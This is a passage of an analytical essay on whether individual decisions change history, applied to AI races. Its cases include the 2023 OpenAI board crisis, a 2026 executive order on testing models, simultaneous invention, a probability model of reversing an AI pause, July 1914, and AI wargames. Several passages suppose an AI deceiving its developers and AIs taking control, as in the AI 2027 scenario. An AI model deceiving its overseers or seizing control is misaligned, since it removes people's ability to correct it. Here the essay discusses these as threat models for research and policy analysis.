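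Filtering candidates for leadership keeps out brilliant leaders as well as disastrous ones. According to the Harvard Gazette (2012), Mukunda believed that a strict selection process can produce competent leaders but will rarely produce a transformative one. He tested this on American presidents and found that those with little experience of high office tended to rank near the top or bottom of historians' lists. Abraham Lincoln, for example, had served a single two-year term in Congress. His main rival for the Republican nomination in 1860, William Seward, had been a governor and then a senator for more than a decade. In the spring of 1861 Seward, by then Lincoln's secretary of state, wanted to give up Fort Sumter to the Confederates. Lincoln sent supplies instead, and the Civil War began at the fort.

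The rankings are a weak test. There have been fewer than fifty presidents, and historians tend to give extreme marks to those who governed in dramatic times, whatever their experience. The test also depends on someone's judgment about which presidents count as filtered. *Does experience really count for leaders* (Fortune, 2012) finds the theory intriguing but says the book leaves its biggest questions unanswered.

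Monarchs help to separate the two explanations, because hereditary succession did not filter rulers whether parliament was strong or weak. If a monarch's ability still stopped mattering where parliament was strong, then constraints alone can make a leader unimportant. The evidence for constraints is therefore much better than the evidence for filtering, but together they give a usable rule that individuals should matter most when they were not filtered beforehand and nobody can overrule them.

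### Five days at OpenAI

On 17 November 2023, four of the six directors of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Formally, the directors answered to nobody. Their non-profit board controlled the company, and Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, had no vote.

Within three days, more than 700 of roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs, unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. Ilya Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal, also signed. Late on 21 November OpenAI announced that Altman would return under a new board.

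If Sutskever had not voted to dismiss Altman, the other three directors would not have had a majority. The dismissal therefore depended on one director's vote, but it changed the leadership for only five days. It did change who supervised Altman, since three of the four directors who had voted against him lost their seats. It had no visible effect on OpenAI's direction, unless it made later directors more reluctant to challenge a chief executive.

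The directors had the kind of power that Byman and Pollack thought increased an individual's influence, but only in the company's legal documents, because in practice the staff could quit together. A French soldier who refused to cross the Niemen in 1812 would have been alone, whereas OpenAI's employees could see one another's signatures and had another job waiting. Many of them also stood to make money from a planned share sale that valued the company at about $86 billion, so their revolt does not prove that they considered Altman irreplaceable.

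The episode also does not show what OpenAI would have done under someone else. Emmett Shear, the board's second choice of interim chief executive, had said that September that if AI was advancing at a speed of ten, he would prefer one or two. He came from the video-streaming company Twitch, which made him about as unfiltered as a candidate could be, and he might have been a very different leader. But if the board had held firm, he would have run a company with almost no staff, while Altman and most of the researchers carried on at Microsoft. The race would probably still have continued, with a delay while they changed jobs.

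A law firm that reviewed the dismissal for the new board concluded in March 2024 that it resulted from a breakdown of trust, not from concerns about safety or the pace of development, so it would also be wrong to treat the dismissal as a failed attempt to slow AI down.

### A phone call to the president

The executive order that Trump postponed in May 2026 depended on far fewer people. Officials had spent weeks negotiating it, after Anthropic built a model called Mythos that was so good at hacking that the company restricted access to it. Under the draft, companies could let the government test their most advanced models for up to 90 days before release. The White House called off the signing ceremony on 21 May about three hours before it was due to start, when some of the invited executives were already on their way to Washington.

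*AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes an official who said that David Sacks had called the president that morning "unbeknownst to anybody". Sacks had stepped down as Trump's AI adviser in March. He reportedly feared that voluntary testing would turn into a licensing system, although he had indicated earlier that week that he would not oppose the order.

Sacks may have been easy to replace. Kahn (2026) reports in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* that Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, who both run companies that build advanced AI, also lobbied the president. Trump may not have needed much persuading, since one of Frazier and Rozenshtein's sources said that he "just hates regulation". It is much harder to argue that Trump was replaceable. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reportedly wanted the order signed, and a president who thought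 like Bessent would probably have signed it that afternoon.

Trump signed an order on 2 June, twelve days after the postponement. It is unclear how much the text had changed. Ferguson called the new version watered down, while Tech Policy Press' *Trump signs previously shelved AI executive order* describes the earlier draft as "nearly identical". The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported on the day of the signing that the extent of the changes was not yet clear. Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) reports the one definite difference, a cut in the testing period from 90 days to 30.

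These descriptions are compatible because the draft contained little to weaken. It was already voluntary and stated that nothing in it authorised compulsory licensing. Sacks's call therefore cannot explain why the United States had no licensing system in June. The signed order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), still directs agencies to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities and decide which models are powerful enough to be covered.

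The shorter period could matter in practice. Frazier and Rozenshtein cite a recent three-month period in which companies released six models. At that rate, if every company took part, the government would have about six models to examine at once under the 90-day limit and about two under the 30-day limit. The 30-day limit would give testers less time to find weaknesses in each model, though companies might be more willing to submit them.

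The callers probably delayed the order by twelve days and may have taken sixty days per model from the testers, but they did not change the policy's direction. Trump was under strong pressure to act. More than 60 of his own supporters, including his former adviser Steve Bannon, had just asked him to require testing, and in a poll that Kahn cites, 79 per cent of Republican voters favoured government tests before release. Sacks may have had more influence while he was in office, when he helped to shape the policy that made a voluntary order seem bold. Looking only at the phone call would miss that, as Greenstein warned.

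Frazier and Rozenshtein blame the White House's lack of a reliable process for settling disagreements about AI. This explains structurally why a personal call could matter, much as Plekhanov explained Madame de Pompadour's influence. It also helps explain why Trump succeeded where OpenAI's directors failed. He could stop the order alone because an unsigned order has no force, whereas the directors needed hundreds of employees to keep working for a chief executive they had not chosen.

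### From kings to company heads

*Do CEOs Matter?* (Bennedsen, Pérez-González and Wolfenzon, 2020) provides direct evidence that chief executives matter to their companies. Danish companies became less profitable when their chief executives spent time in hospital, while the illness of other senior managers had no similar effect. Ottinger and Voigtländer cite research by Clark, Murphy and Singer, who found that chief executives mattered most where ownership and governance gave weak or ambiguous guidance. OpenAI fits that description in 2023, when a charity controlled its business.

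A company that promotes from within will rarely appoint anyone as unsuitable as Carlos II, so its possible leaders should differ from one another less than monarchs do. Satya Nadella, for example, had worked at Microsoft for more than twenty years before he took over. Founders like Zuckerberg aren't screened before they run their companies, and he also holds a majority of Meta's shareholder votes. If the rule is right, his personal views should affect Meta more than Nadella's affect Microsoft. But Zuckerberg's engineers can leave for a rival much more easily than a king's subjects could leave the country, and the OpenAI revolt showed how much the threat of leaving can limit a chief executive or a board.

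The timescale is different too. Jones and Olken compared five-year periods and left out the year the leader died, to avoid mistaking the turmoil of a handover for the effect of a new leader. In *AI 2027*, everything from the committee's vote to the last month humans could keep control would fit inside that omitted year. Their results support the idea that an autocrat's policies add up over time, but they don't show what a different person would do in a crisis lasting weeks.

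Leaders may also matter to their own countries or companies without changing the larger trend, as Plekhanov claimed. When an able king won a city, another ruler usually lost it. A gifted chief executive might likewise take customers from a rival while AI advanced at the same speed overall. The studies of growth cannot settle this because, by design, they remove worldwide changes before measuring the effects of individuals. If economists studied AI companies the same way, and one chief executive persuaded all the others to slow down, the results would not show that person's influence, because every company would have slowed down together.

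## Whether someone else would have built it anyway

A gifted chief executive can take a rival's customers only if the rival sells something similar, and AI companies often do build similar systems within months of each other. Inventors did the same long before AI. Simultaneous invention, in which two or more people or teams independently make the same discovery at about the same time, is the best evidence that inventors are replaceable. Plekhanov had to guess what Napoleon's rivals would have done in his place, but we don't have to guess about the jet engine because a second inventor independently built one.

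### Ogburn, Thomas and Merton

Ogburn and Thomas (1922), in *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, listed 148 inventions and discoveries that several people had made independently at about the same time. They concluded that once the preconditions for an invention exist, somebody will make it. Their list suggests that a society can do without any particular inventor, which goes further than Spencer, who had shown only that an inventor needs his society.

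Kelly (2010) quotes one of their rhetorical questions: "Given the railroad and electric motors, is not the electric railroad inevitable?" They argued the same about the steamboat, which is a less convincing example because an idea can be obvious long before anyone gets it to work. *The Steamboat Inventors* (2022) explains that the weight of the machinery sank many early steamboats, and that builders had to design the hull, engine, transmission and propulsion to work together.

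*Is Science Inevitable?* (2025) reports that the sociologist Robert Merton later studied 264 cases from between 1600 and 1950. He went further than Ogburn and Thomas, claiming that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples" (quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*), so only those made once need a special explanation. Henry Cavendish, for example, left many discoveries unpublished when he died, and other scientists made them again. If he had published them, others would have had no reason to repeat the work, and he would look irreplaceable. This is plausible, but it also protects Merton's theory from counterexamples, because he can say of any discovery made only once that others would have made it if it hadn't been published.

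In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, Merton (1963) was more careful about inevitability. He pointed out that historians know who solved a problem but usually not how many others tried and failed, so nobody knows how many scientists, and of what ability, it takes to make a solution likely within a given time. If a funder supports only one team to avoid duplication, the discovery may no longer be inevitable. Merton also thought that one great scientist does the work of a considerable number of lesser ones, who would eventually make the same discoveries between them. Losing the great scientist would then delay those discoveries, which in a race may matter as much as losing them.

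### How often it happens

A list of simultaneous discoveries shows that they happen but not how common they are, because nobody lists the discoveries that only one person made. In *How common is independent discovery?*, Clancy looked for studies that avoid this problem. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 scientists, 1.2 per cent said that someone had already beaten them to the result they were working on. If they were halfway through their projects on average, about 2.5 per cent of projects would be beaten to their result before they were finished. Among structural biologists, who record nearly all their work in one database, the figure is 2.9 per cent.

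Suppose a scientist drops an idea, and each year there is a 2.5 per cent chance that somebody else publishes it. The chance that nobody has published it after twenty years is 60 per cent. But important problems attract more people. In one protein database, the most popular group of related proteins received almost fifty times as many submissions as the typical group. If the yearly chance is 10 per cent, the chance that nobody publishes the idea within twenty years falls to 12 per cent. Clancy concludes that the main advances in science don't depend much on any one scientist, but that minor ones do, and that the ideas most likely to be lost are those whose importance nobody recognises in advance.

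If one company stopped trying to build superintelligence, others would probably continue, since several are spending enormous sums on it because they expect it to be important. Progress on methods for making it safe may depend more on particular people. If few people are looking for a particular method and one of them gives up, it may be years before anyone else finds it.

In *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*, Potter (2025) examined about 190 important inventions from 1800 to 1970 and found that 105 had more than one plausible attempt behind them. In 72 cases, or 38 per cent of the total, more than one attempt succeeded or nearly did. That share is high but well short of what Lemley claims in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor*, which is that two or more teams independently invented almost all significant technologies at nearly the same time.

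These counts depend on what one accepts as the same invention. Julius Lilienfeld patented a kind of transistor in 1926, before suitable materials existed to build it. Potter counts this as an earlier description but not a success. *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics* (2014) records doubts about whether the conservation of energy, a standard example of multiple discovery, was really one discovery that several people made.

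Independence is even harder to establish. Thomas Hancock patented a process for hardening rubber, but apparently began work on it only after examining a sample of Charles Goodyear's. Potter tried to leave out copies like this, but he kept inventors who may merely have heard of one another's efforts. In *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (2025), a computer-aided search led to 64 papers that reported simultaneous discoveries, but in 30 of them the same authors had spread their findings over several publications.

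Wars provide a better test because they cut scientists off from one another. Clancy describes research showing that during the First World War, when journals from enemy countries arrived more than a year late, scientists on the two sides worked on increasingly different topics. Soviet and American mathematicians also drifted apart during the Cold War. Persi Diaconis, an American, had been stuck on a problem for twenty years when he learned that Soviet mathematicians had worked extensively on such problems. So some simultaneous discoveries probably happen because people read the same journals. AI researchers read the same papers and often change employers, which makes their companies easier to replace than companies that worked in isolation.

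### Mechanize's argument

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) apply this history to AI in *The future of AI is already written*. They founded Mechanize, a start-up that wants to automate the whole economy. They compare humanity to "a roaring stream flowing into a valley" and argue that barriers can only delay its arrival.

Their evidence begins with simultaneous inventions. In 1886, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the process that manufacturers still use to make aluminium. Hans von Ohain in Germany and Frank Whittle in Britain first ran their jet engines about a month apart in 1937. On 14 February 1876, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both filed papers for a telephone, Bell's as the fifth entry of the day and Gray's as the thirty-ninth. The telephone is their most striking example but not their best, because Gray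 filed only a caveat, a notice of an invention he had yet to perfect. Potter was unsure whether to class Gray's work as a serious attempt or only a description.

Barnett and colleagues add that after more than 10,000 years apart, the Spanish and the Aztecs both had irrigation, tax officials, professional armies and the number zero. They also estimate that enough computing power to train GPT-4 first became available around 2020. OpenAI trained the model in 2022.

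Convergence explains why several people have the same idea, but not why nobody can stop them from building it. The essay's explanation for that is economic and military incentives. Governments could restrict nuclear power because coal and gas did much the same job, but nuclear weapons had no substitute, and many countries built them. Britain banned the export of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, and smugglers took the designs abroad anyway. In the 1990s the United States tried to restrict strong encryption and failed within five years. Barnett and colleagues accept that the world has so far refrained from cloning people, but point out that cloning would take decades to give anyone an advantage.

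They conclude that people will develop any technology that offers a quick and overwhelming advantage. They count AI that replaces workers as one, because a thousand robots can clean a thousand rooms with nobody there, while a better vacuum cleaner still needs a person in the room. They say the only real choice is whether to hasten full automation or wait for others to do it, and they think people should be glad about this. The piece ends with an advertisement for software engineers.

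The nuclear example is weaker evidence about countries than it looks. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons today, although many more could build them, and South Africa dismantled the six it had. But an invention needs only one builder to exist, so restraint by most countries does little to refute Barnett and colleagues on that point.

### Order, timing and ownership

Luke Drago named his reply, *Technocalvinism* (2025), after John Calvin's belief that God decides in advance who will be saved. Drago accepts that inventions depend on earlier inventions, but argues that people can still choose which of the available ones to develop first. For example, nothing in physics requires tools for attacking computers to come before tools for defending them. Drago also runs a start-up whose goal is to build AI that helps people work instead of replacing them.

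Drago's best example is renewable energy. Governments subsidised solar and wind power while these were still more expensive than coal, manufacturers learned to make the equipment more cheaply as they sold more of it, and both can now compete with fossil fuels. That took decades, during which coal did a lot of damage. He recognises that AI may allow less time. He thinks the market for tools that help workers will be strong only while ordinary people still earn money to spend on them, so he wants to develop those tools now.

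Drago also disputes the comparison between the Spanish and the Aztecs. The peoples of Mexico put wheels on toys but did not use them for transport. The usual explanation is that they had no animals to pull carts. He replies that they could have used wheelbarrows, and that the Incas, who did have llamas, loaded goods onto the animals' backs. Either way, the example shows that a society can invent something without using it as an outsider would expect.

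Drago also argues, less successfully, that Mechanize would not need to recruit anyone if automation were really inevitable. But a prediction that something will happen can include the work of the people who want it to, as Plekhanov's arithmetic shows. Drago's objection that the theory is hard to refute is stronger. If its supporters can dismiss any technology that people decline to build as not important enough, no example of restraint will count against the theory.

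An inevitable outcome can also happen in different ways and at different times. Keller, in *Water Above the Ocean*, agrees that technology largely shapes societies and thinks Britain was bound to lose its empire. But Canada and Australia became independent gradually and peacefully, while in India millions of people lost their homes and hundreds of thousands died. Keller's main concern about AI is that faster development leaves less time to prepare. Suppose researchers will know how to align a superintelligence by 2031. If companies build one in 2032, it may be safe, but if they build it in 2030, it may not be, even though superintelligence was inevitable in both cases.

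Ownership is open to choice in the same way. *human agency at stake* accepts that automation is inevitable but argues that societies can still decide who owns it and who benefits. Incentives may constrain that choice too, since the first owners will have money and power to defend their position. Yudkowsky and Soares would say that even safety isn't open to choice as long as companies use anything like current methods. Barnett and colleagues' examples can't settle that disagreement, because they concern whether people invent something, not whether it works as intended.

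### Proofs by rival teams

Mathematics is a cleaner test case than telephones because a theorem has an exact statement and a computer can check a proof. If a conjecture had been open for more than forty years and two teams, both using AI, then proved it within a few weeks of each other, the most likely explanation would be that circumstances had changed for everyone in the field. AI that can do research mathematics would be an obvious candidate for that change. But the second proof might not be an independent discovery, because once people hear that someone has solved a problem, they know it can be solved.

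Suppose the team that published first worked for an AI company, and the other team accuses the company of adopting its method after hearing about its unpublished work. If the accusation is false, the case is a good example of what Merton described. If it is true, the company might not have found the proof alone, but it needed very little help to overtake the other team. A company considering a pause has to worry about rivals either way, because a competitor who can copy quickly is as much of a threat as one who can invent. The difference matters more before anyone has done the work, because rivals who depend on copying have nothing to copy if the company never starts the project.

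AI could also help answer Merton's question about how many people have to try. A company could run the same search for a proof several times, with a different number of AI agents each time. If 10,000 agents working independently had a 90 per cent chance of finding the proof, 1,000 would have only about a 21 per cent chance in the same time. Real agents running on the same model reason in similar ways and share their results, so the true figure could be quite different, but the company could measure it, which nobody could do with Victorian inventors.

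Generalising far from such a case would be a mistake, because a famous conjecture is among the problems most likely to have several solvers. Two teams whose AI systems had learned from similar material would also be less independent than Hall and Héroult, even without any leak. Two companies can also build equally capable AI systems but give them different goals, safeguards and customers, whereas a theorem is the same whoever proves it.

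### The choice about using it

Suppose one AI company is four months ahead of its nearest rival and decides not to build superintelligence. If the rival goes ahead, the world will have it four months later than it otherwise would. In Greenstein's terms, the first company's decision to build would have been a dispensable action, at least with respect to whether superintelligence exists.

If the leader builds the system and finds signs that it is deceiving its developers, the company can shut it down, keep using it in secret or sell it to the army. Given the rival's progress, someone else will almost certainly face the same choice soon, but they may choose differently. The rival may have a more cautious chief executive, or a government that ignores warnings. Anyone who argues that the decision is as replaceable as the invention must also show that the same pressures would lead both companies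 to make the same choice. Sometimes they would, especially if the companies were as closely matched as those in the AI Futures Project's scenario.

Nuclear weapons illustrate the gap between whether a technology gets built and how it is used. The American monopoly on the bomb was never going to last, and Soviet spies helped end it. But only the United States has used the bomb in war. This is partly because Harry Truman had no nuclear retaliation to fear in 1945, whereas most later leaders with the bomb did. Even so, it is far from obvious that Stalin would have made the same decisions as Truman if only the Soviet Union had had the bomb.

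A company that goes ahead is also easier to replace than one that holds back. If three companies each have a 30 per cent chance of continuing to use a suspect system, and they decide independently, the chance that at least one will continue is 66 per cent. A single cautious company cannot prevent that, but it can use its lead to warn the others or prepare for what they may do. When Anthropic restricted access to Mythos, it could not stop competitors from building a model equally good at hacking, but it could give maintainers of important software a chance to fix their systems first. A rival a few months behind might have built an equally capable model and sold it to everyone on the first day.

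## Whether one decision can change the ending

A company that holds back a dangerous AI for a few months achieves little if its rivals catch up and events return to their old course. Structuralists such as Plekhanov expect most decisions to have this little effect. Anyone who defends a story like *AI 2027*, in which a committee's vote changes the ending, therefore has to explain why race pressure would not undo that vote.

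### The argument from speed and permanence

Scenario writers can reply that there would be no time to undo a bad decision. Once AIs do most AI research, only weeks or months may pass between a decision and its consequences, which is less time than elections, lawsuits, strikes or new power stations take. Secrecy also leaves the decision to a handful of people, whose quirks may not average out as those of a large population would. The result is also permanent, because nobody can vote out a superintelligence that has taken control, or wait for it to die as they could with a bad king, or repeal what it does as a parliament can repeal a bad law. Economic forces that would have corrected the mistake within ten years would therefore act too late.

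The argument that one decision can change the ending requires that events move fast, few people decide, and the result is permanent. A run on a currency is fast, but the country survives it and can rebuild its reserves. Only 55 men attended the convention that wrote the American constitution, but Americans have since amended it 27 times.

The AI Futures Project thinks its scenario of three closely matched companies would unfold in much the same way in 2030 or 2035, because its course depends less on the date than on how fast AI "takes off" towards superintelligence. A ten-year takeoff would span at least two American presidential elections. A structuralist may point out that the speed of takeoff is itself an impersonal condition, like those that gave Madame de Pompadour her power.

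### How long a decision has to last

An illustrative model helps to show how much depends on time. Suppose that humans are 50 percentage points more likely to keep control if a company shuts down a suspect AI than if it goes on using it. That gap matters only if the shutdown lasts until the outcome is settled. Suppose also that someone is equally likely to reverse the decision in any month, and that the danger then returns to what it would have been anyway. The effect of the decision is:

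effect = (P₁ − P₂) × (1 − r)ⁿ

P₁ is the chance that humans keep control with the shutdown, P₂ is the chance without it, r is the monthly chance of reversal, and n is the number of months until the outcome is settled. The numbers are invented to illustrate the model.

With a 20 per cent chance of reversal each month, the shutdown has a 51 per cent chance of lasting three months, so its effect is 0.5 × 0.51, or about 0.26. Its chance of lasting 24 months is under 0.5 per cent, and the effect falls to 0.002. With a 5 per cent monthly chance of reversal, the effect is about 0.43 over three months and 0.15 over 24 months.

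| Monthly chance of reversal | Effect over 3 months | Over 12 months | Over 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.43 | 0.27 | 0.15 |
| 20% | 0.26 | 0.03 | 0.002 |

The same shutdown therefore matters about 180 times as much in the most favourable case as in the least favourable one.

Scenario writers and structuralists can disagree about every number in the model. Kokotajlo and colleagues give one decision a very large effect on the outcome. Yudkowsky and Soares would put the effect of a single company's decision close to zero, and so would someone who thinks the suspect AI was harmless all along.

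Structuralists expect a high chance of reversal, which would probably change over time. A company two months ahead might face a 5 per cent chance of reversal in each of those months and a 50 per cent chance in every month after it lost its lead. Its pause would have a 45 per cent chance of lasting three months, but less than a 0.1 per cent chance of lasting a year. But a pause can also win defenders. In the hopeful ending of *AI 2027*, outside researchers use the slowdown to find evidence against Agent-4, and few people would want to switch Agent-4 back on after that.

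The time until the outcome is settled may be the hardest number for scenario writers to defend. The hopeful ending needs the slowdown to last only three months, but Kokotajlo now thinks alignment would probably take more than a year. With a 20 per cent chance of reversal each month, lengthening the slowdown from three months to twelve cuts the effect of the vote from 0.26 to 0.03.

A decision to carry on doesn't have to last nearly as long. In the disastrous ending, humans probably lose their last chance about two months after the vote. A decision with a 20 per cent monthly chance of reversal has a 64 per cent chance of lasting two months, but only a 7 per cent chance of lasting twelve. Even if people are equally likely to reverse either decision, a reckless one can therefore become permanent while a cautious one could still be reversed before somebody makes AI safe.

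A faster takeoff helps the scenario writers' argument only if it speeds up the outcome more than the pressure to reverse the decision. If both moved twice as fast, the decision would be no more likely to survive. A 20 per cent monthly chance of reversal over 24 months gives it the same chance of surviving as a 36 per cent monthly chance over 12 months. A fast takeoff could plausibly protect a committee's decision from courts, elections and strikes, which move at human speed, but it is much less likely to protect it from a rival AI company whose own AIs are speeding up its research.

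The model probably understates the effect of a short pause, because in the model, reversing a decision undoes all its effects. Five weeks without Agent-4 might leave behind a new law or a frightened public.

### The July crisis of 1914

The outbreak of the First World War is a good historical comparison because it happened quickly and few people decided it. Gavrilo Princip shot Archduke Franz Ferdinand, the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne, on 28 June 1914, and Britain entered the war 37 days later. The historian Herwig reports that between five and perhaps ten people in each country made the decision to fight. In *Decisions for War*, Hamilton includes monarchs, ministers, soldiers, party leaders and ambassadors among them.

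*Causal explanations, necessary conditions, and case studies* (Goertz and Levy, 2005) brings together scholars who disagree about whether the First World War depended on the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand. Richard Ned Lebow, who ran the missile-crisis experiment with Tetlock, argues that it did. The assassination nearly failed. That morning one of Princip's accomplices threw a bomb, which rolled off the folded roof of the archduke's car and exploded under the next one. Franz Ferdinand went on to the city hall, then insisted on visiting an officer wounded by the bomb. On the way, the leading car took a wrong turning, and his driver followed it and stopped to back up where Princip happened to be standing.

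Lebow thinks the killing of Franz Ferdinand changed several things at once. It removed the most influential opponent of war in Vienna, who had warned that fighting Russia would destroy one or both of the ruling dynasties. Oskar Potiorek, the governor of Bosnia, was in the same car and favoured attacking Serbia. The historian Samuel Williamson suggests that Vienna would have responded differently if Potiorek had died and Franz Ferdinand had lived.

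The assassination also helped the German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg. He thought he could not fight without the support of the Social Democrats, who were unlikely to back a war that Austria had plainly provoked. After Sarajevo he could present Germany as a bystander and Russia as the aggressor. He and Kaiser Wilhelm could also move towards war in small steps, each time telling themselves that someone else was responsible. Lebow considers it extremely unlikely that another incident would have had all these effects.

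Lebow's argument also depends on timing. Germany feared that by 1917 Russia's new railways and larger army would make it impossible to defeat France first and then Russia. Austria-Hungary felt threatened by Serbia after the Balkan Wars of 1912 and 1913. Russia had backed down in an earlier Balkan crisis and resolved not to do so again. These troubles had largely separate causes, and Lebow thinks they made war acceptable to enough governments for only about two years. If peace had lasted until 1917, German generals might have had to plan for defence and would have had less reason to strike first. In *Counterfactuals, History and Fiction* (2009), Lebow gives Europe at least an even chance of another peaceful decade if the war had not begun in 1914.

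Even this estimate allows for a general war in up to half of the alternative histories. If the assassination made war nearly certain, then by Lebow's figures it raised the chance by 50 percentage points or more. That would make it one of the most consequential murders in history, though Europe would still have been dangerous without it.

An article from the American Historical Association gives the usual structuralist answer, that Princip provided a trigger and another might have served. Lebow recalls an American official who compared such pretexts to streetcars, because another would always come along. Levy explains why that might have been true here. German leaders could see their military advantage disappearing, so they would have looked for another opportunity to fight while they still had it. If, for example, they had a 30 per cent chance each year of finding and using such an opportunity,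 the chance of war within three years would be 66 per cent.

Lebow can reply that Germany and Austria had already let opportunities for war pass. German leaders rejected their generals' demands for war in 1905 and 1912, and Austria considered attacking Serbia three times between December 1912 and October 1913 but did not. Levy thinks the pressure to fight was growing each year, so earlier restraint is a poor guide to what Germany would have done in 1916. They disagree mainly about how often a suitable crisis would have come along and how likely Germany was to use it.

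William Thompson tried to measure the underlying danger by combining four indicators: how often rival states clashed, how far alliances had divided the powers into two camps, the decline of the leading world power, and the rise of the leading European one. On a scale from 0 to 1, the score was mostly between 0.2 and 0.35 until the early 1890s and reached 0.67 in 1910–13. But it was already above 0.4 between 1895 and 1909, when no general war broke out. Thompson writes only that another trigger "might have (not would have)" had the same result.

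Paul Schroeder goes further and calls the war unavoidable, though he accepts that chance played a part in how it started. He compares Europe to an old car with bad brakes on a steep mountain road. A careful driver might reach the bottom, but after enough mistakes a crash becomes inevitable, whichever bend it happens on. By 1914, he argues, governments could no longer seriously consider the steps that would have kept the peace. That may be too strong, because the great powers' ambassadors had met in London in 1912 and 1913 and kept the Balkan Wars from spreading.

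War plans reduced the leaders' choices before the crisis began. The German army had designed its plan with little advice from politicians. Bethmann Hollweg hoped to keep Britain neutral, but he did not learn until 31 July that the invasion of Belgium, which made British intervention far more likely, had to begin on the third day of mobilisation. Levy doubts that the plans were the main cause of the war, since they reflected older alliances and beliefs. Herwig, in *“Military Doomsday Machine”?*, argues that leaders chose war deliberately, on calculations of power. This is good evidence that small groups made the decisions, but weaker evidence that different people in the same posts would have chosen differently.

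The last days of July also show that a decision can fail to last even in a very fast crisis. On 29 July Tsar Nicholas II cancelled an order for general mobilisation after a telegram from Wilhelm, but his ministers and generals changed his mind the next afternoon. Austria had declared war on Serbia on 28 July, and nobody managed to reverse that, although Wilhelm wanted the Austrians to halt in Belgrade and negotiate. The orders that set armies moving outlasted the attempts to stop them, as a structuralist would expect when every government fears that a rival will move first, though one crisis cannot establish a rule.

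### Running history more than once

Nobody can rerun July 1914 with a different driver, but researchers and teachers can start many copies of a smaller world from the same point and compare the results.

Salganik, Dodds and Watts, in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), did this with 14,341 people and 48 songs by unknown bands. Some participants chose songs without seeing other people's choices. The researchers randomly assigned each of the rest to one of eight separate "worlds", where they could see how often earlier participants in that world had downloaded each song. Every song started with no downloads. If quality alone determined success, the same songs should have been the most popular in every world.

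The same songs did not become hits in every world. A song called "Lockdown" ranked 26th among people who chose independently, but it came first in one world and 40th in another. When Salganik and colleagues strengthened social influence by listing songs in order of popularity, the hits became bigger and harder to predict. Quality still mattered, because the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well. Salganik and Watts (2009) found much the same pattern with a very different group of participants.

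This is strong evidence that history can be contingent without leaders, since thousands of ordinary listeners produced the different winners. It is awkward for structuralists who expect large numbers of people to behave predictably. But a structuralist could fairly say that some of the experiment's results were very predictable, including that each world would have a few huge hits and many failures.

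*Leading the Herd Astray*, a follow-up experiment, tested whether the effect of a single intervention lasts. It reversed the popularity rankings shown to some of its 12,207 participants, so that the least popular songs appeared to be the most popular. For most songs the false ranking gradually became true, but the very best songs recovered their popularity in the long run. In terms of the reversal model, the best songs' quality pushed them back toward their earlier position, and most songs had nothing to do this. A company's decision to pause would be more like the demotion of one of the best songs, because rivals and investors would keep pushing against it.

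Each year, students of Ada Palmer, a historian at the University of Chicago, act out the papal election of 1492, which Rodrigo Borgia won. They receive goals and resources but no script. According to *Ada Palmer Inventing the Renaissance*, a review of her book, about sixty students take part over three weeks, and each gets more than twenty pages about their character. UChicago News describes the sealed envelopes, costumes and chapel.

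Pluralistic's *Against the great forces of history* reports that four serious candidates emerge every year. Two are always the same, because their families have built up so much power, and the other two vary. A war usually follows the election, but the alliances change. One can therefore predict whether a powerful family will have a candidate, but not which city an army will sack. The review compares this to a steam engine, where an engineer can ignore which molecules collide, but *Ada Palmer Inventing the Renaissance* points out that people in history are the molecules and care very much whom they bump into.

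The Sword and the Sandwich quotes Palmer's conclusion that even the most powerful people cannot control events well enough to get what they want. This fits the case for contingency better than it fits great-man theory. For example, a cardinal's choice may change who becomes pope without giving him the pope he hoped for.

Palmer also wrote the starting conditions. If she gives two cardinals more money and allies than anyone else, their success every year partly reflects her judgement about what mattered in 1492. The differences between years are better evidence, because she didn't plan them. But even these may reflect the behaviour of sixty modern students, who risk nothing by trying something bold, more than that of the College of Cardinals.

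### Games about AI

In Intelligence Rising, a tabletop game about AI strategy, teams play the American and Chinese governments and AI developers such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu. A 2024 study drew on the experience of people who had run 43 games over four years. Races between the teams recurred and made the situation less stable. Players often reached international agreements and then had trouble keeping them. Cybersecurity was repeatedly important, and unexpected crises could change the course of a game.

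The recurring races fit a structuralist account and the crises fit a contingent one, but the 43 games were not independent tests of either because they shared a set of rules. Players may also have raced because they thought a game about an AI race required it. The study relied on facilitators' impressions, which may overrepresent dramatic games because they are easier to remember.

The AI Futures Project used about 25 of its own exercises when it wrote *AI 2027*, so similarities between the exercises and the scenario are weak evidence for the scenario.

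In one of its recent games, the American government was unusually competent and worried about AI, and humans won easily after it led an international agreement to pause. In another, China was the competent and worried country, the other players behaved as they expected real governments and companies to behave, and the AIs won easily. China's competence and concern achieved much less because it had much less leverage than the United States.

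This is what Byman and Pollack, or Plekhanov, would expect. It also makes *AI 2040: Plan A*'s reliance on a wise American president easier to understand. But each version was played only once, with its own players. The AI player also drew its goals at random from a range that included good and bad ones, so luck may explain part of the difference.

Repeating a scenario helps only if there are enough runs. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of a "Robot Insurgency" crisis at RAND, an American research organisation. If a crisis were equally likely to end in either of two ways, four runs would all end the same way one time in eight. Identical endings in four games would therefore be weak evidence that the ending was inevitable.

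### When only leaders get a part

These games have a more basic problem as evidence about who makes history. Designers who cast the players as leaders have already assumed that leaders decide. In the RAND exercise, everyone plays a member of the National Security Council's Principals Committee, the senior officials who advise the president on security. The players discuss options their staffs have prepared, then recommend one. They may choose differently from one run to the next, but nobody plays the engineers who could ignore the order or the investors who could make it too expensive.

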